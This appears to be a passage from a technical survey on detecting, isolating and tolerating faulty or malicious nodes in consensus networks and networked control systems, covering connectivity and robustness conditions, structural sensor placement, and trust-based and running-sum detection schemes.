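Pirani and colleagues give an example of a network with six nodes, random integer weights and starting values of 3, −1, 4, −4, 7 and 11. Node 4 is malicious and adds −8 at the first update and −12 at the second. Node 1 has three neighbours, and three separate paths lead to it from each of the other two nodes. Using the values at steps 0, 1 and 2, node 1 calculates that misbehaviour by node 4 is consistent with them and recovers all six starting values.

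Node 6 cannot identify the malicious node in the same attack. Nodes 4 and 5 form a cut between node 6 and node 2, so node 6 could get the same measurements if node 5 were misbehaving and the starting values were different. The condition therefore applies to each observing node separately. A node can recover every starting value if and only if every cut between it and any other node has at least 2k + 1 nodes. A designer who needs only one trustworthy monitor can add links around that monitor instead of strengthening the whole network.

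### Random faults and coordinated attacks on eight nodes

Pasqualetti and colleagues illustrate the difference between faulty and malicious nodes with an eight-node consensus network whose links form the edges of a cube. Nodes 1 to 4 go round the top face, and nodes 5 to 8 are directly below them in the same order. The weights are random. The connectivity is 3, so each well-behaved node should be able to identify two faulty nodes but only one malicious node.

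Nodes 3 and 7 first add random signals, and node 1, which has no direct link to either, tries to identify which nodes are misbehaving. It uses the Complete Identification algorithm, which in this example needs filters for 35 sets of three suspects. In the set {3, 4, 7}, the residual for node 4 settles at zero, so node 1 rules out node 4. It rules out nodes 2, 5, 6 and 8 in the same way using four other sets, which leaves only nodes 3 and 7.

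Nodes 6 and 8 can defeat this method if they work together. Node 1 receives values from nodes 2, 4 and 5. Node 5 gives a weight of 0.2472 to node 6 and 0.3125 to node 8, so if node 6 adds 1 to its value and node 8 subtracts 0.791, the effects on node 5 cancel. At the same step, node 6's change raises node 2 by 0.303 and node 8's lowers node 4 by 0.320. Node 1 would have received the same values if nodes 2 and 4 had made these changes themselves while nodes 6 and 8 followed the rule.

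Nodes 6 and 8 can continue this indefinitely by choosing later inputs that keep their deviations in the same ratio. Node 1 can then never determine whether {2, 4} or {6, 8} is responsible. As in the proof above, the four nodes form a vertex cut between nodes 1 and 5 on one side and nodes 3 and 7 on the other. Pasqualetti and colleagues calculate the inputs from the state of the whole network, which the attackers would have to know. In the version described here, nodes 6 and 8 need only the weights, because they can plan their deviations in advance.

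Two random faults at nodes 6 and 8 would almost never have the right ratio. Without that ratio, node 5 would deviate too. Nodes 2 and 4 have no link to node 5, so node 1 could conclude that they are not the only misbehaving nodes.

Counting paths gives the same thresholds. To rule out a suspected node that is behaving correctly, the observing node must separate that node's signal from those of k faulty nodes, which requires k + 1 paths. To identify k malicious nodes, it must separate their signals from those of k other nodes that could imitate them. This requires 2k paths, plus one more because the starting values are unknown.

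### Does the definition of "malicious" beg the question?

Pasqualetti and colleagues' formal definition of "malicious", taken literally, makes the theorem on faulty nodes nearly circular, because nodes count as faulty only if the others can identify them. The theorem guarantees only that, when the connectivity is k + 1, every set of k nodes has some identifiable inputs.

The result is more useful as a statement about almost all inputs. With a connectivity of k + 1, another set of k nodes can imitate the misbehaviour only if the inputs satisfy exact equations at every step, and random signals do so with probability zero. With a connectivity of k, some sets have no identifiable inputs at all. This version does not depend on what anyone calls the nodes, but it still assumes that faults resemble random signals. Two units with the same defect may add equal amounts, which is how nodes 2 and 4 in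 the ring make node 3 look faulty. (The ring's connectivity is too low for the theorem to cover two faulty nodes, but the example shows that faults can satisfy an exact equation by accident.)

Under this definition, no set of k nodes can be malicious in a network with a connectivity of 2k + 1 and suitable weights, even if an attacker controls all of them. This is because k nodes in such a network have no unidentifiable inputs. The theorem on malicious nodes still holds, since it covers every possible input. A designer who expects an attacker should therefore use a connectivity of 2k + 1, whether or not the definition labels the nodes malicious.

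The definition of an unidentifiable input also varies between versions of the paper. In a draft dated February 2011, Pasqualetti and colleagues call an input unidentifiable only if a set of nodes sharing no members with the true set could explain the measurements. An input by nodes 2 and 3 could then count as identifiable even if the observing node cannot tell whether node 2 acted with node 3 or node 4. The other version requires only that the two sets differ, which is closer to what someone repairing the network needs. The connectivity thresholds are the same in both.

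### Discarding extreme values needs a different kind of network

Mean-subsequence-reduced algorithms work without identifying the malicious nodes. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, study one such algorithm under the assumption that each node has at most F malicious neighbours. At every step, each node discards the F largest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It likewise discards the F smallest of the values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

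This filter keeps every well-behaved node within the range of the well-behaved nodes' starting values. If a node kept a malicious value larger than every well-behaved value, it would already have discarded F values at least as large, which would also have to be malicious. The node would then have F + 1 malicious neighbours, one more than the assumed maximum. The same argument applies to values that are too small. The filter also limits the effect of a false starting value, which the identification methods cannot detect.

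Nodes can stay within the range and still never agree. Suppose the top four nodes of the cube start at 0, the bottom four start at 1, and every node uses the filter with F = 1. Each node discards the value of its one neighbour on the opposite face, because only that value differs from its own. No value ever changes, even though every node is well-behaved.

Adding links within each half does not help. Pirani and colleagues give the example of a network in which each node is linked to every other node in its own half and to exactly one node in the other. With 20 nodes, the connectivity is 10, which is enough to identify four malicious nodes. Yet if one half starts at 0 and the other at 1, the filter with F = 1 again discards every value that crosses between the halves.

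Zhang and Sundaram therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two nonempty, non-overlapping sets of nodes, at least one set contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that set. The network of two joined halves is only 1-robust, because each node has just one neighbour in the other half.

The filter reaches agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. To see why, consider the well-behaved nodes that currently hold the highest value and those that hold the lowest. A node in one of these groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of them are malicious, so at least F + 1 are well-behaved and hold less extreme values. The node can discard only F of those, so it has to use at least one, which moves it inwards. (The full proof also has to rule out that the moves become too small to close the gap.)

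Being (F + 1)-robust is necessary but not sufficient, and Zhang and Sundaram construct a 2F-robust network in which the filter fails. The condition can be exact if F limits the number of malicious nodes in the whole network instead of in each neighbourhood. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) show in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* that the filter then works if and only if, for every two disjoint sets of nodes, the nodes with at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own set include all of one set or number at least F + 1 in total. If there were only F of these nodes, the attacker could take them over and prevent the two sets from agreeing.

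Higher connectivity does not imply higher robustness. LeBlanc and colleagues compare a nine-node network that has connectivity 5 but is not 3-robust with another network that is 3-robust despite having connectivity of only 3. The nine-node network has the minimum connectivity needed to identify two malicious nodes, but the filter with F = 2 can fail on it even when no malicious nodes are present.

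| | Identifying malicious nodes | Discarding extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the network | Connectivity of at least 2k + 1 | (2F + 1)-robust is enough |
| Limit on malicious nodes | k in the whole network | F among each node's neighbours |
| What each node must know | All the links and weights, and k | Its neighbours' values, and F |
| Computation | A search over sets of k nodes, or a large bank of filters | Sorting the neighbours' values at each step |
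| Same message to all neighbours | Required | Not required |
| Result | The reported starting values and who misbehaved | A common value within the well-behaved nodes' starting range |

The difference in computation grows quickly. In a network of 100 nodes with up to three malicious ones, the search by Sundaram and Hadjicostis may have to test 161,700 sets. With measurements from 100 steps, a node with seven neighbours checks each set against a system of 800 equations, while the filter only sorts seven numbers per step.

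The filter requires robustness, which is harder for a designer to check than connectivity. Standard algorithms for finding separate paths can calculate a network's connectivity in a reasonable time, whereas checking robustness directly requires examining every pair of separate sets of nodes. Neither Zhang and Sundaram nor LeBlanc and colleagues had an efficient way to do this for an arbitrary network. It is easier to build robustness in from the start, because an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new node joins, provided the new node receives values from at least r existing nodes.

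## Reading detectability from the network's pattern alone

The tests described so far require the exact weights, which engineers seldom know in a large network, but they usually know which nodes use values from which others. They can work out what follows from that pattern alone using structural systems theory, which dates from Lin's 1974 work on controllability.

### Fixed zeros and free numbers

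A structured system replaces each number in A, B and C with one of two symbols. A 0 is a fixed zero, where no link exists, and a star is a free number, which can take any value independently of the others. The four-node ring has the pattern

```
     *  *  0  *
A =  *  *  *  0
     0  *  *  *
     *  0  *  *
```

Suppose an outside monitor reads the values of nodes 2 and 4 and knows all the starting values, while nodes 1 and 3 may misbehave. Let d_1 and d_3 be the amounts by which they depart from their healthy values, and let a_ij be the weight that node i gives to node j. The misbehaviour stays hidden only if nodes 2 and 4 never change, which requires

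a_21 d_1 + a_23 d_3 = 0

a_41 d_1 + a_43 d_3 = 0

at every step. The only solution is d_1 = d_3 = 0, unless

a_21 a_43 − a_23 a_41 = 0

Any three of these weights determine the fourth, so randomly drawn weights satisfy this equation with probability zero. The monitor can therefore detect nodes 1 and 3 for almost all weights, which control theorists call a generic property.

The same reasoning applies to any property that depends on the rank of a matrix. The rank drops only where certain polynomials in the free numbers equal zero, and a polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero on a set with no volume. Therefore, if one choice of weights succeeds, almost all choices do. If no choice succeeds, the designer has to change the links or the sensors.

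### Counting separate paths

The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every input, state and measurement, and an arrow for each free number. A linking is a set of paths from inputs to measurements that share no dots. The central theorem is that a structured system is generically left-invertible if and only if a linking joins all the inputs to measurements. When the monitor is given the starting state, left-invertibility means that every misbehaviour is detectable.

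Pasqualetti and colleagues prove the theorem in two steps. If a full linking exists, setting every other link to zero sends each input along its own chain to its own measurement. The inputs are then detectable with these weights, and also with almost all others. If no full linking exists, the inputs must pass through fewer nodes than there are inputs. Their effects merge there, and some combination of them cancels out for any choice of weights.

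In the ring, nodes 2, 3 and 4 can misbehave together without node 1 detecting it, whatever the weights. This is because every path from node 3 passes through node 2 or node 4, so the largest linking has size 2.

Standard algorithms find the largest linking quickly. *Structural Invertibility and Optimal Sensor Node Placement for Error and Input Reconstruction* (2019) reports that the test is efficient even for nonlinear systems with thousands of states. It also treats model errors as unknown inputs, so engineers can use the same graph to check whether they could reconstruct those errors from measurements.

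### When the starting state is unknown

A full linking is not enough if the monitor doesn't know the starting state. Suppose only nodes 2 and 4 of the ring misbehave. Node 1 measures both directly, so the linking has size 2 and the system is left-invertible. But if the hidden motion involves node 3 alone, so that x_0 = (0, 0, 1, 0), the equation for an invariant zero becomes

(zI − A) x_0 = (0, −a_23, z − a_33, −a_43)

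Nodes 2 and 4 can supply any values for the second and fourth entries. The third entry must be zero, so z = a_33, the weight node 3 gives its own state. The ring therefore has an invariant zero at a_33 for every choice of weights. With equal weights, this is the 1/3 found earlier. A designer can make the hidden motion fade faster by lowering a_33 but cannot remove the zero.

A connectivity of 2k + 1 rules out such zeros for any 2k nodes and almost all weights, because it leaves a spare path to the measurements. In virtually all practical systems, invertibility alone is not enough to reconstruct inputs from outputs, according to *Sparsity in control problems* (2026). *Minimum Structural Sensor Placement for Switched Linear Time-Invariant Systems and Unknown Inputs* (2021) gives graph conditions for recovering both the state and the inputs, even in systems that switch between modes. Checking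 these conditions takes time proportional to at most the square of m(n + p), for m modes, n states and p unknown inputs. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the smallest set of variables to measure.

### A power grid with three generators and six buses

In Pasqualetti and colleagues' model of a small power grid, an attacker who manipulates buses 4 and 5 can make two generators unstable without disturbing generator 1, whose angle and frequency the monitor measures. This is possible because the poor choice of sensors creates a bottleneck. The model's twelve states are the rotor angle and frequency of each of the three generators and the voltage angle at each of the six buses.

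Every path from the attacked buses to these two measurements passes through the voltage angle at bus 1 and then through the frequency of generator 1. The largest linking therefore has size 1, so the attacker has a combination of inputs that the monitor cannot detect, whatever the values of the grid's parameters.

In Pasqualetti and colleagues' numerical example, the attacker chooses any signal for bus 5 and passes it through a fixed filter to get the signal for bus 4. The filter's response stays within about 8% of −1 at every frequency, so the attacker removes at bus 4 roughly what they add at bus 5. Generators 2 and 3 absorb the entire disturbance.

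If the monitor measures the voltage angle at bus 6 instead of generator 1's frequency, it still has two sensors, but one path can now end at bus 6 while the other goes through generator 1, so the linking has size 2. Four invariant zeros remain, at about −1.69 ± 1.81i and −0.81 ± 0.23i, so an attacker can hide only a motion that decays, and only if the monitor does not know the grid's state when the attack starts.

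### Choosing sensor locations

By Menger's theorem, the size of the largest linking equals the size of the smallest bottleneck, where a bottleneck is a set of nodes that blocks every path from the inputs to the measurements. An extra sensor therefore enlarges the linking only if it is on the inputs' side of every smallest bottleneck. In the grid example, a third sensor on generator 1 or its bus would not have helped. In the ring, when nodes 2, 3 and 4 are all suspects, nodes 2 and 4 form a bottleneck, so another sensor would help only at node 3.

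This rule also covers fault isolation. A dedicated scheme requires only left-invertibility, so it exists for almost all weights when a linking joins all the suspects to measurements. Commault and Dion used this structural approach to study sensor location for diagnosis in 2007, and again with Agha in 2008. Jia and colleagues group this work with studies of whether fault isolation is possible for at least one system with a given pattern. This is a generic property, so if faults can be isolated in one such system, they can be isolated in almost all of them.

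Finding the smallest adequate set of sensors can be much harder than checking a given set. *On Diagonalizable Systems with Random Structure* (2026) notes that the placement problem for estimating chosen functions of the state is open in general, but can be solved quickly when the pattern is "structurally diagonalizable". A pattern qualifies if, for example, separate cycles cover all the nodes. Consensus networks in which every node uses its own value should therefore qualify, because each node's link to itself is a cycle.

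Sensors can also fail. *Algorithms for Robust Dedicated Actuator Placement* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for actuators, which a designer must place before knowing which of them will fail. Reversing every arrow in the graph turns controllability into observability, so its methods should also apply to sensors.

### Failed links and nodes

A broken link changes the network itself. Describing the change as an added input ignores the fact that the failure can only remove a known link. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems*. They compare the healthy network with the damaged one from the same starting state and call the failure detectable if the measurements differ for at least one starting state. They prove that the measurements then differ for almost every starting state.

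If each node has a single state, a link failure is generically detectable exactly when some path leads from the receiving end of the link to a sensor. One sensor anywhere in the ring is therefore enough to detect any failed link. If the nodes are more complicated subsystems, distance also matters, because a disturbance may die out after passing through a certain number of them. In an example with five identical subsystems and six links, a sensor can detect a failed link only if it is at the link's receiving end or one step downstream. A sensor at node 1 can detect three of the six possible failures.

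Choosing where to place sensors is a hitting-set problem. Each node that receives a link has a list of places where a sensor could detect that link's failure, and the goal is to find the smallest set of places that includes at least one from every list. No known algorithm solves all large problems of this kind quickly. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the sensor that covers the most remaining lists. For q lists, it uses at most 1 + ln q times the minimum number of sensors. For the five-node example, Zhang and colleagues present four sensors as the optimum, at nodes 1, 2, 4 and 5, but under their distance condition three are enough, for instance at nodes 2, 4 and 5.

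If the candidate link failures have no links in common and each is generically detectable, the monitor can identify which one occurred without extra sensors, for almost all weights. A broken link's effects cannot be adjusted to imitate another failure, as a malicious node's can. The result can fail when candidates share links. In the five-node network, a sensor at node 1 detects the loss of link 4→5 but cannot show whether link 3→4 has also failed.

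Zhang and colleagues also remove one bus at a time from a standard nine-bus power grid. Without noise, a single sensor at any bus is enough to identify the missing bus. With noisy measurements, they compare one, two and three sensors after the loss of bus 1, and the larger sets detect the loss sooner. Their conditions don't require the weights, but the standard detectors do, and they leave designing a detector that works without the weights to future work.

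In a consensus network, the starting state matters more than "almost every" suggests, because the nodes are always moving towards agreement, and once they agree, losing a link does not change their states. Fattore and Valcher (2026) point out in *On the Discernibility of Topology Changes in Networked LTI Systems* that the usual stricter definition can therefore never hold in such a network, because it requires a visible change from every starting state. They propose a definition that excludes only the states of agreement.

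In the healthy run of the ring, node 3 starts at 9 and the others at 0. If node 3 loses its link from node 2 and adds that link's weight to its own, its next value changes by (x_3 − x_2)/3. This change is 0.33 if the link fails at step 2 but only 0.04 if it fails at step 4, so an operator who suspects a broken link may have to disturb the network to find it.

The equal-weight ring also does not meet Fattore and Valcher's new definition. If nodes 2 and 3 start at 9 and nodes 1 and 4 start at 0, then by symmetry nodes 2 and 3 stay equal at every step while all four values are still changing. Someone who saw every node could not tell whether the link between nodes 2 and 3 was working.

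### Equal weights can be the exception

Engineers often choose equal weights rather than random ones, and in the ring equal weights fall in the exceptional set. For the monitor that reads nodes 2 and 4, setting every weight to 1/3 makes the expression a_21 a_43 − a_23 a_41 equal to 1/9 − 1/9, or zero. If node 1 adds whatever node 3 subtracts, neither reading changes. Nodes 1 and 3 can therefore misbehave indefinitely without being detected, even though the linking has size 2, with one path from node 1 to node 2 and another from node 3 to node 4.

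In *Fault detection and isolation for systems defined over graphs*, Rapisarda, Everts and Camlibel prove more generally that if two suspects are equally far from every other node and all links have the same weight, no placement of sensors on the other nodes lets the observer separate their faults. Nodes 1 and 3 are such a pair, though changing one weight would separate them in this example.

Observability can fail in the same way. Pirani and colleagues' graph condition requires that every state have a path to a measurement, and that separate cycles and paths ending at measurements together cover all the states. The ring satisfies this even if node 1 measures only its own value, since each node's link to itself is a cycle. With equal weights, however, node 1 cannot tell nodes 2 and 4 apart. The tutorial *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*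 (2026) still presents this structural test as an efficient way to check observability. A designer who uses it should also check the final weights.

Pasqualetti and colleagues extend the linking theorem to weights that must satisfy linear constraints, as those of a power grid do. But their proof sets the weights of unused links to zero, which the constraints may forbid. For example, if all the ring's weights must be equal, which is a linear constraint, a full linking still exists but no choice of weights makes the system left-invertible. The extension therefore holds only if the constraints leave enough freedom in choosing the weights. Requiring each row to sum to 1 leaves enough freedom in the ring, because a node can move weight from a link to itself.

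Positive weights rule out some exceptions. In one example by Zhang and colleagues, a broken link affects the sensor by two routes, and the failure is invisible if a_1 a_2 + a_3 a_4 = 0, where each product is the strength of one route. This cannot happen with positive weights, because both products are then positive. (The printed matrix puts the sensor at node 3, but the formula fits a sensor at node 2.) In the ring, the exception depended on a difference between two products, which can be zero even when all the weights are positive.

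### Conditions that hold for all weights

A designer who cannot accept exceptions can look for patterns that work for every choice of nonzero weights. Jia and colleagues use patterns that mark each entry as zero, nonzero or unknown. They build a matrix with one column for each suspect's residual direction, which is the first effect of its misbehaviour on the measurements. An observer can isolate the faults for all weights if the columns are linearly independent for all values the pattern permits.

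A colouring procedure checks this independence. It finds a measurement that responds to exactly one remaining suspect, with an effect that is certainly nonzero, and removes that suspect. It repeats this step until it can remove no more. If it removes every suspect, the guarantee holds.

Suppose node 1 observes the ring and the suspects are nodes 2 and 3. Node 2's misbehaviour first appears in the measurement of x_2 alone, while node 3's first appears in the measurements of both x_2 and x_4. Because the measurement of x_4 responds only to node 3, the procedure removes node 3 first. Only node 2 then remains in the measurement of x_2, so the procedure succeeds, and node 1 can separate the two suspects for all nonzero weights. With the outside monitor and nodes 1 and 3 as suspects, each measurement responds to both, so the procedure cannot start.

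Rapisarda and colleagues give a similar condition based on distance. They link each suspect to its nearest sensors, then look for ways to assign every suspect a different sensor using those links. If the chosen sensors allow exactly one such assignment, the observer can separate the faults for all weights under which a node's influence reaches another node as soon as the shortest path allows, without cancelling. In their ten-node example, sensors at nodes 3 and 4 meet the condition for two suspects. Moving the sensor at node 4 to node 2 creates a second possible assignment, so the theorem no longer determines whether the observer can separate the faults.

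Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jia and colleagues give an example in which the table looks as if its columns could be dependent, but its determinant is always −c_1 c_3 c_5 c_6, which is nonzero because every factor is. This happens because multiplying patterns discards the relations between entries. Shali, van Waarde and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Properties of pattern matrices with applications to structured systems*. Multiplying a column of two nonzero numbers by a row of two nonzero numbers always gives a matrix of rank 1, but the pattern of the product is four stars, which also fits matrices of rank 2. Jia and colleagues left finding a necessary and sufficient condition as an open problem. They also did not require the observer's error to fade, so a practical design needs a separate check for that.

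Recent work applies the all-weights approach to larger networks. *Scalable Sensor Placement for Cyclic Networks with Observability Guarantees* (2025) chooses sensors for water distribution networks so that the state is observable for every set of parameters that fits the pattern. *On the Strong Structural Controllability of Matrix-Weighted Networks* (2026) uses symmetries in the network to find an upper bound on how much of the state can be observable. A designer can use such a bound to see early on that a layout needs another sensor.

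### Close to the exceptional set

Misbehavior can be detectable but still hard to notice if the weights are very close to the exceptional set. If node 2 in the ring gives node 1 a weight of 1/3 + ε and node 3 a weight of 1/3 − ε, and the other weights stay equal, then misbehavior by nodes 1 and 3 is detectable for any nonzero ε. Suppose node 1 holds its value 1 above where it should be and node 3 holds its value 1 below. Node 4's value does not change, and node 2's settles only 3ε above normal.

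The table shows how many readings of node 2 the monitor must average before the shift is three times the standard error, assuming each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| ε | Shift at node 2 | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 10,000 |

The pattern is the same in all three rows, so no structural test can distinguish them. In *Structural Systems Theory*, Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020) accept that the theory gives only a qualitative answer, and argue that quantitative calculations may take too much computation for large systems. For monitoring, a sensible compromise is to use the pattern to rule out sensor layouts that cannot work, then calculate the size of the residuals for the few that remain.

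## Extra information that lowers the connectivity requirement

Identifying k malicious nodes requires a connectivity of 2k + 1 if the observing node knows only the weights and the values its neighbours report. In the four-node ring, node 1 can't always tell node 2's misbehaviour from node 4's, because it receives no values directly from node 3. Additional information about node 3, or about the neighbours themselves, could let node 1 distinguish the two cases. This information can come from several sources, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail.

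### Two-hop messages

In *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication*, Yuan and Ishii (2021) have every node broadcast its new value and the values used to calculate it, so its neighbours can redo the calculation. In their nine-node example, node 2 starts at 10 and its neighbours at 8, 4, 9 and 6, so it sends the average, 7.4, along with all five numbers.

A node that breaks the rule has to falsify its list to make the arithmetic work. Suppose all four nodes of the ring start at 0 and node 2 adds 3 to its first update. It sends 3, and must also list a value for node 3:

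- If it lists the true value, 0, the average comes to 0 instead of 3, and both its neighbours detect the error.
- If it lists 9, the average is correct and node 1 finds nothing wrong. But node 3 also hears the message, and it knows that it sent 0.

An honest neighbour therefore always catches a node that misbehaves alone, but the other nodes still have to find out. Node 4's list gives node 3's value as 0, so node 1 has one report of 9 and one of 0. Node 3's accusation can reach node 1 only through node 2 or node 4, and node 4 might have invented the accusation.

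One of Yuan and Ishii's two schemes solves this with secure mobile agents, which visit the accusing node, check its evidence and broadcast the verdict to all nodes. The honest nodes then detect up to k malicious nodes and still reach agreement if the connectivity is at least k + 1 and every two linked nodes share at least k − 1 neighbours. The ring meets these conditions for k = 1. A nine-node network with connectivity 4 meets them for k = 3, which would otherwise require a connectivity of 7.

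The common neighbours are needed to catch linked malicious nodes that cover for each other. If node 3 were also malicious, it would not flag the 9. Only an honest node that receives messages from both nodes in such a pair can expose them, and the other k − 2 malicious nodes may all be among the pair's common neighbours.

The other scheme replaces the mobile agents with majority votes. A node accepts a value from two hops away only if most of the neighbours relaying it agree, so it needs 2k + 1 relays for each node at that distance. If all links are two-way, this doesn't lower the connectivity requirement. Each node in a smallest vertex cut has neighbours on both sides of the cut. Two of these neighbours on opposite sides have no direct link, so they need 2k + 1 neighbours in common. All of these lie in the cut, so the cut contains at least 2k + 1 nodes. The scheme does require less knowledge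 and computation, because each node needs a map of the network only up to two hops away and checks a few averages instead of running a large bank of filters.

Yuan and Ishii simulated 100 sensors at random positions. When the malicious nodes held a value of 120, outside the honest nodes' starting range of 0 to 100, the voting and mobile-agent schemes both succeeded about as often as ordinary averaging without attackers. When each malicious node instead falsified one value in its list, the voting scheme did worse than discarding extreme values. Adding 16 longer-range relay stations made the voting scheme perform almost as well as the mobile-agent scheme.

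### Running sums that expose past errors

Sending two-hop messages at every step is expensive. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García (2024), in *Invariant Properties of Linear-Iterative Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Application to Error Detection*, show how to check a node's whole history at once. Averaging works like a set of bank accounts, in that a node's present value equals its starting value plus everything it has received minus everything it has passed on. If T_i(t) is the sum of node i's values at all steps before t, node 2 in the ring must satisfy

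x_2(t) = x_2(0) + (T_1(t) + T_3(t) − 2T_2(t))/3

If node 2 has misbehaved, the two sides differ by the total it added. The nodes broadcast their running sums instead of their values, and their neighbours can recover the values by subtracting consecutive sums. Node 1 then lacks only T_3, node 3's running sum, so every node occasionally transmits its running sum at higher power to reach nodes two hops away.

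One such transmission exposes the attack in which nodes 2 and 4 hide node 3's starting value of 9. No detector could find this attack from node 1's usual measurements. In the first three steps, node 3's values are 9, 3 and 1, so its running sum T_3 is 13, while the other running sums are 0. Nodes 2 and 4 should therefore both be at 13/3, or about 4.33, but they are at 0.

The stronger transmission works because it briefly links nodes 1 and 3. If nodes 2 and 4 had to relay T_3, they could falsify it. The check also misses errors that cancel out, such as when node 2 adds 3 and later subtracts 3. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García prove that if every node passes the check and no more errors follow, the network still converges to the correct average. That is enough for computing an average, but a vehicle might already have braked in response to the wrong values.

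Running sums can also undo damage. In *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023), the same two researchers have each node that stops trusting a neighbour subtract everything it received from that neighbour and add back everything it sent. Take the run in which node 3 holds its value at 9 while the others start at 0. By step 4, node 2 has reached 5.78. It has received 36/3 = 12 from node 3 and passed on 12/3 = 4, so it corrects its value to

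5.78 − 12 + 4 = −2.22

Node 4 does the same. Node 1 is at 4.44, so the three honest values now sum to zero. If the honest nodes continue averaging without node 3, they converge to 0 instead of 9, and 0 is the true average of their starting values.

The honest nodes always recover this average if they form a connected network and each of them eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly. The method also removes a malicious node's false starting value. If a node has excluded an honest neighbour by mistake, it can reverse the correction. But the corrections can be abrupt. Node 2 jumps to −2.22 although every honest node started at 0, and such a jump could be dangerous if the value were a speed command.

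### Independent trust signals

To make these corrections, a node has to know which neighbours to trust. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each message comes with a trust reading between 0 and 1, obtained independently of its content. The readings average more than 1/2 for honest neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones.

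Radio signals can provide such readings. A robot can measure how strongly a signal arrives from each direction. Messages from the same transmitter have very similar directional profiles, so these measurements expose a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many nodes.

A single reading may say very little, so each node adds up how far the readings lie above or below 1/2 and trusts a neighbour as long as the total is not negative. If a malicious neighbour's readings average 1/2 − c, the probability that the node still trusts it after m independent readings is at most

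exp(−2mc²)

In Yemini and colleagues' simulations, c is 0.05, so the formula guarantees an error rate of 1% only after about 920 readings. The real error rate falls much faster, because the formula allows for the most erratic readings possible. The table gives a normal approximation of this rate for their noisiest case, where the readings have a standard deviation of 0.17. The last column applies that rate to their largest attack, in which 30 malicious nodes are each linked to all 15 honest ones.

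| Readings, m | Upper limit from the formula | Estimated error rate | Malicious links still trusted, out of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | 7.4% | 34 |
| 50 | 78% | 2.1% | 9 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| 150 | 47% | 0.02% | 0.1 |

Yemini and colleagues have the nodes collect readings before they start averaging, because a malicious value that gets in early can permanently shift the result. In the simulations, waiting 100 steps kept the error small and waiting 150 made it negligible, consistent with the table. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), each robot instead starts averaging immediately but keeps mixing in its own starting value, with a weight that reflects how unsure it is about its neighbours.

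The theorem requires only that the honest nodes form a connected network and that the readings are informative and independent. However many malicious nodes there are, with probability 1 every honest node classifies all its neighbours correctly from some step onward, and the honest nodes agree. The possible error in the agreed value shrinks exponentially with the length of the wait. Without trust readings, the connectivity limit would allow at most two malicious nodes in the simulated layout. The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) lists a similar guarantee for networks that solve optimisation problems together.

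The readings may not be independent if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still, as Yemini and colleagues acknowledge. The same error could then recur in every reading, and collecting more would not help. The signal also has to suit the attack. A hijacked robot with its own radio has a unique profile, so it would probably pass the Sybil test while reporting a false position. A running total is also slow to reflect changes. If a node's readings average 0.55 for 1,000 steps and then 0.45, its neighbours will keep trusting it for roughly another 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't depend on where the readings come from, so a monitor of a learned agent's internal activations could supply them if it met the same conditions.

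### Comparing reports with one's own measurements

If all the nodes measure the same thing, they can judge one another without a separate trust signal. Paritosh and Kaplan (2026), in *Resilient Tracking with Strongly Malicious Agents*, study nodes that track a common moving signal. Each node i scores its neighbour j by the running average of

(z_i − x_j)² / (2V_i)

where z_i is node i's own measurement, V_i is the variance of its noise and x_j is the estimate that node j reports. Node i ignores neighbours whose score exceeds a threshold and gives the others less weight the higher they score. Paritosh and Kaplan call this likelihood-gated consensus.

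Suppose a malicious neighbour of node i reports its own measurement plus a bias Δ. If both nodes have a noise variance of 1, the neighbour's score settles near 1 + Δ²/2, which is 5.5 for a bias of 3. With a threshold of 2, the probability that node i still accepts this neighbour falls exponentially with time. In a simulation where 25 of the 50 nodes were malicious, with biases between 2.5 and 5, the method performed about as well as a standard tracking algorithm with every link to a malicious node removed in advance.

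The guarantee that honest nodes also keep one another is much weaker. With 25 honest nodes and a noise variance of about 1, the proof yields a suitable threshold only if the bias exceeds about 17, even for a constant signal. Paritosh and Kaplan did not see this problem in simulation and expect that a better proof could remove it.

However, the method misses small biases. In the example with a threshold of 2, a node can indefinitely add a bias of up to 1.4, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise. Paritosh and Kaplan point out that the running average also makes the method vulnerable to sudden attacks. After 1,000 normal steps with an average score of 1, a single report could be wrong by more than 40 without pushing the average above 2. They suggest averaging over a limited window instead.

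*Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general question of what a receiver can learn from correlated measurements when some senders send false reports. The sensors report directly to a central decoder, which knows how honest measurements are distributed and may have measurements of its own. The decoder must either calculate a chosen function of the true measurements almost correctly or name a malicious sensor.

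If two sensors watch the same series of coin flips and their reports differ on 10% of the flips, a decoder that sees none of the flips cannot tell which sensor is sending false reports. If the decoder can read the coin itself, but correctly only 80% of the time, its readings will match the accurate sensor's reports on 80% of flips and the other sensor's on only 74%. Over 10,000 flips, chance typically shifts each figure by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the decoder can identify the misbehaving sensor.

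A decoder can sometimes compute a function of the sensors' measurements without identifying which sensors are malicious. For two sensors, at most one of them malicious, Anilkumar and colleagues prove that the decoder can compute the function if and only if, whenever the reports are consistent with either sensor being malicious, the function has the same value in both cases. They extend the result to any number of sensors, but collusion makes the problem harder because malicious sensors can pool their measurements to produce more convincing false reports.

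### Protected nodes

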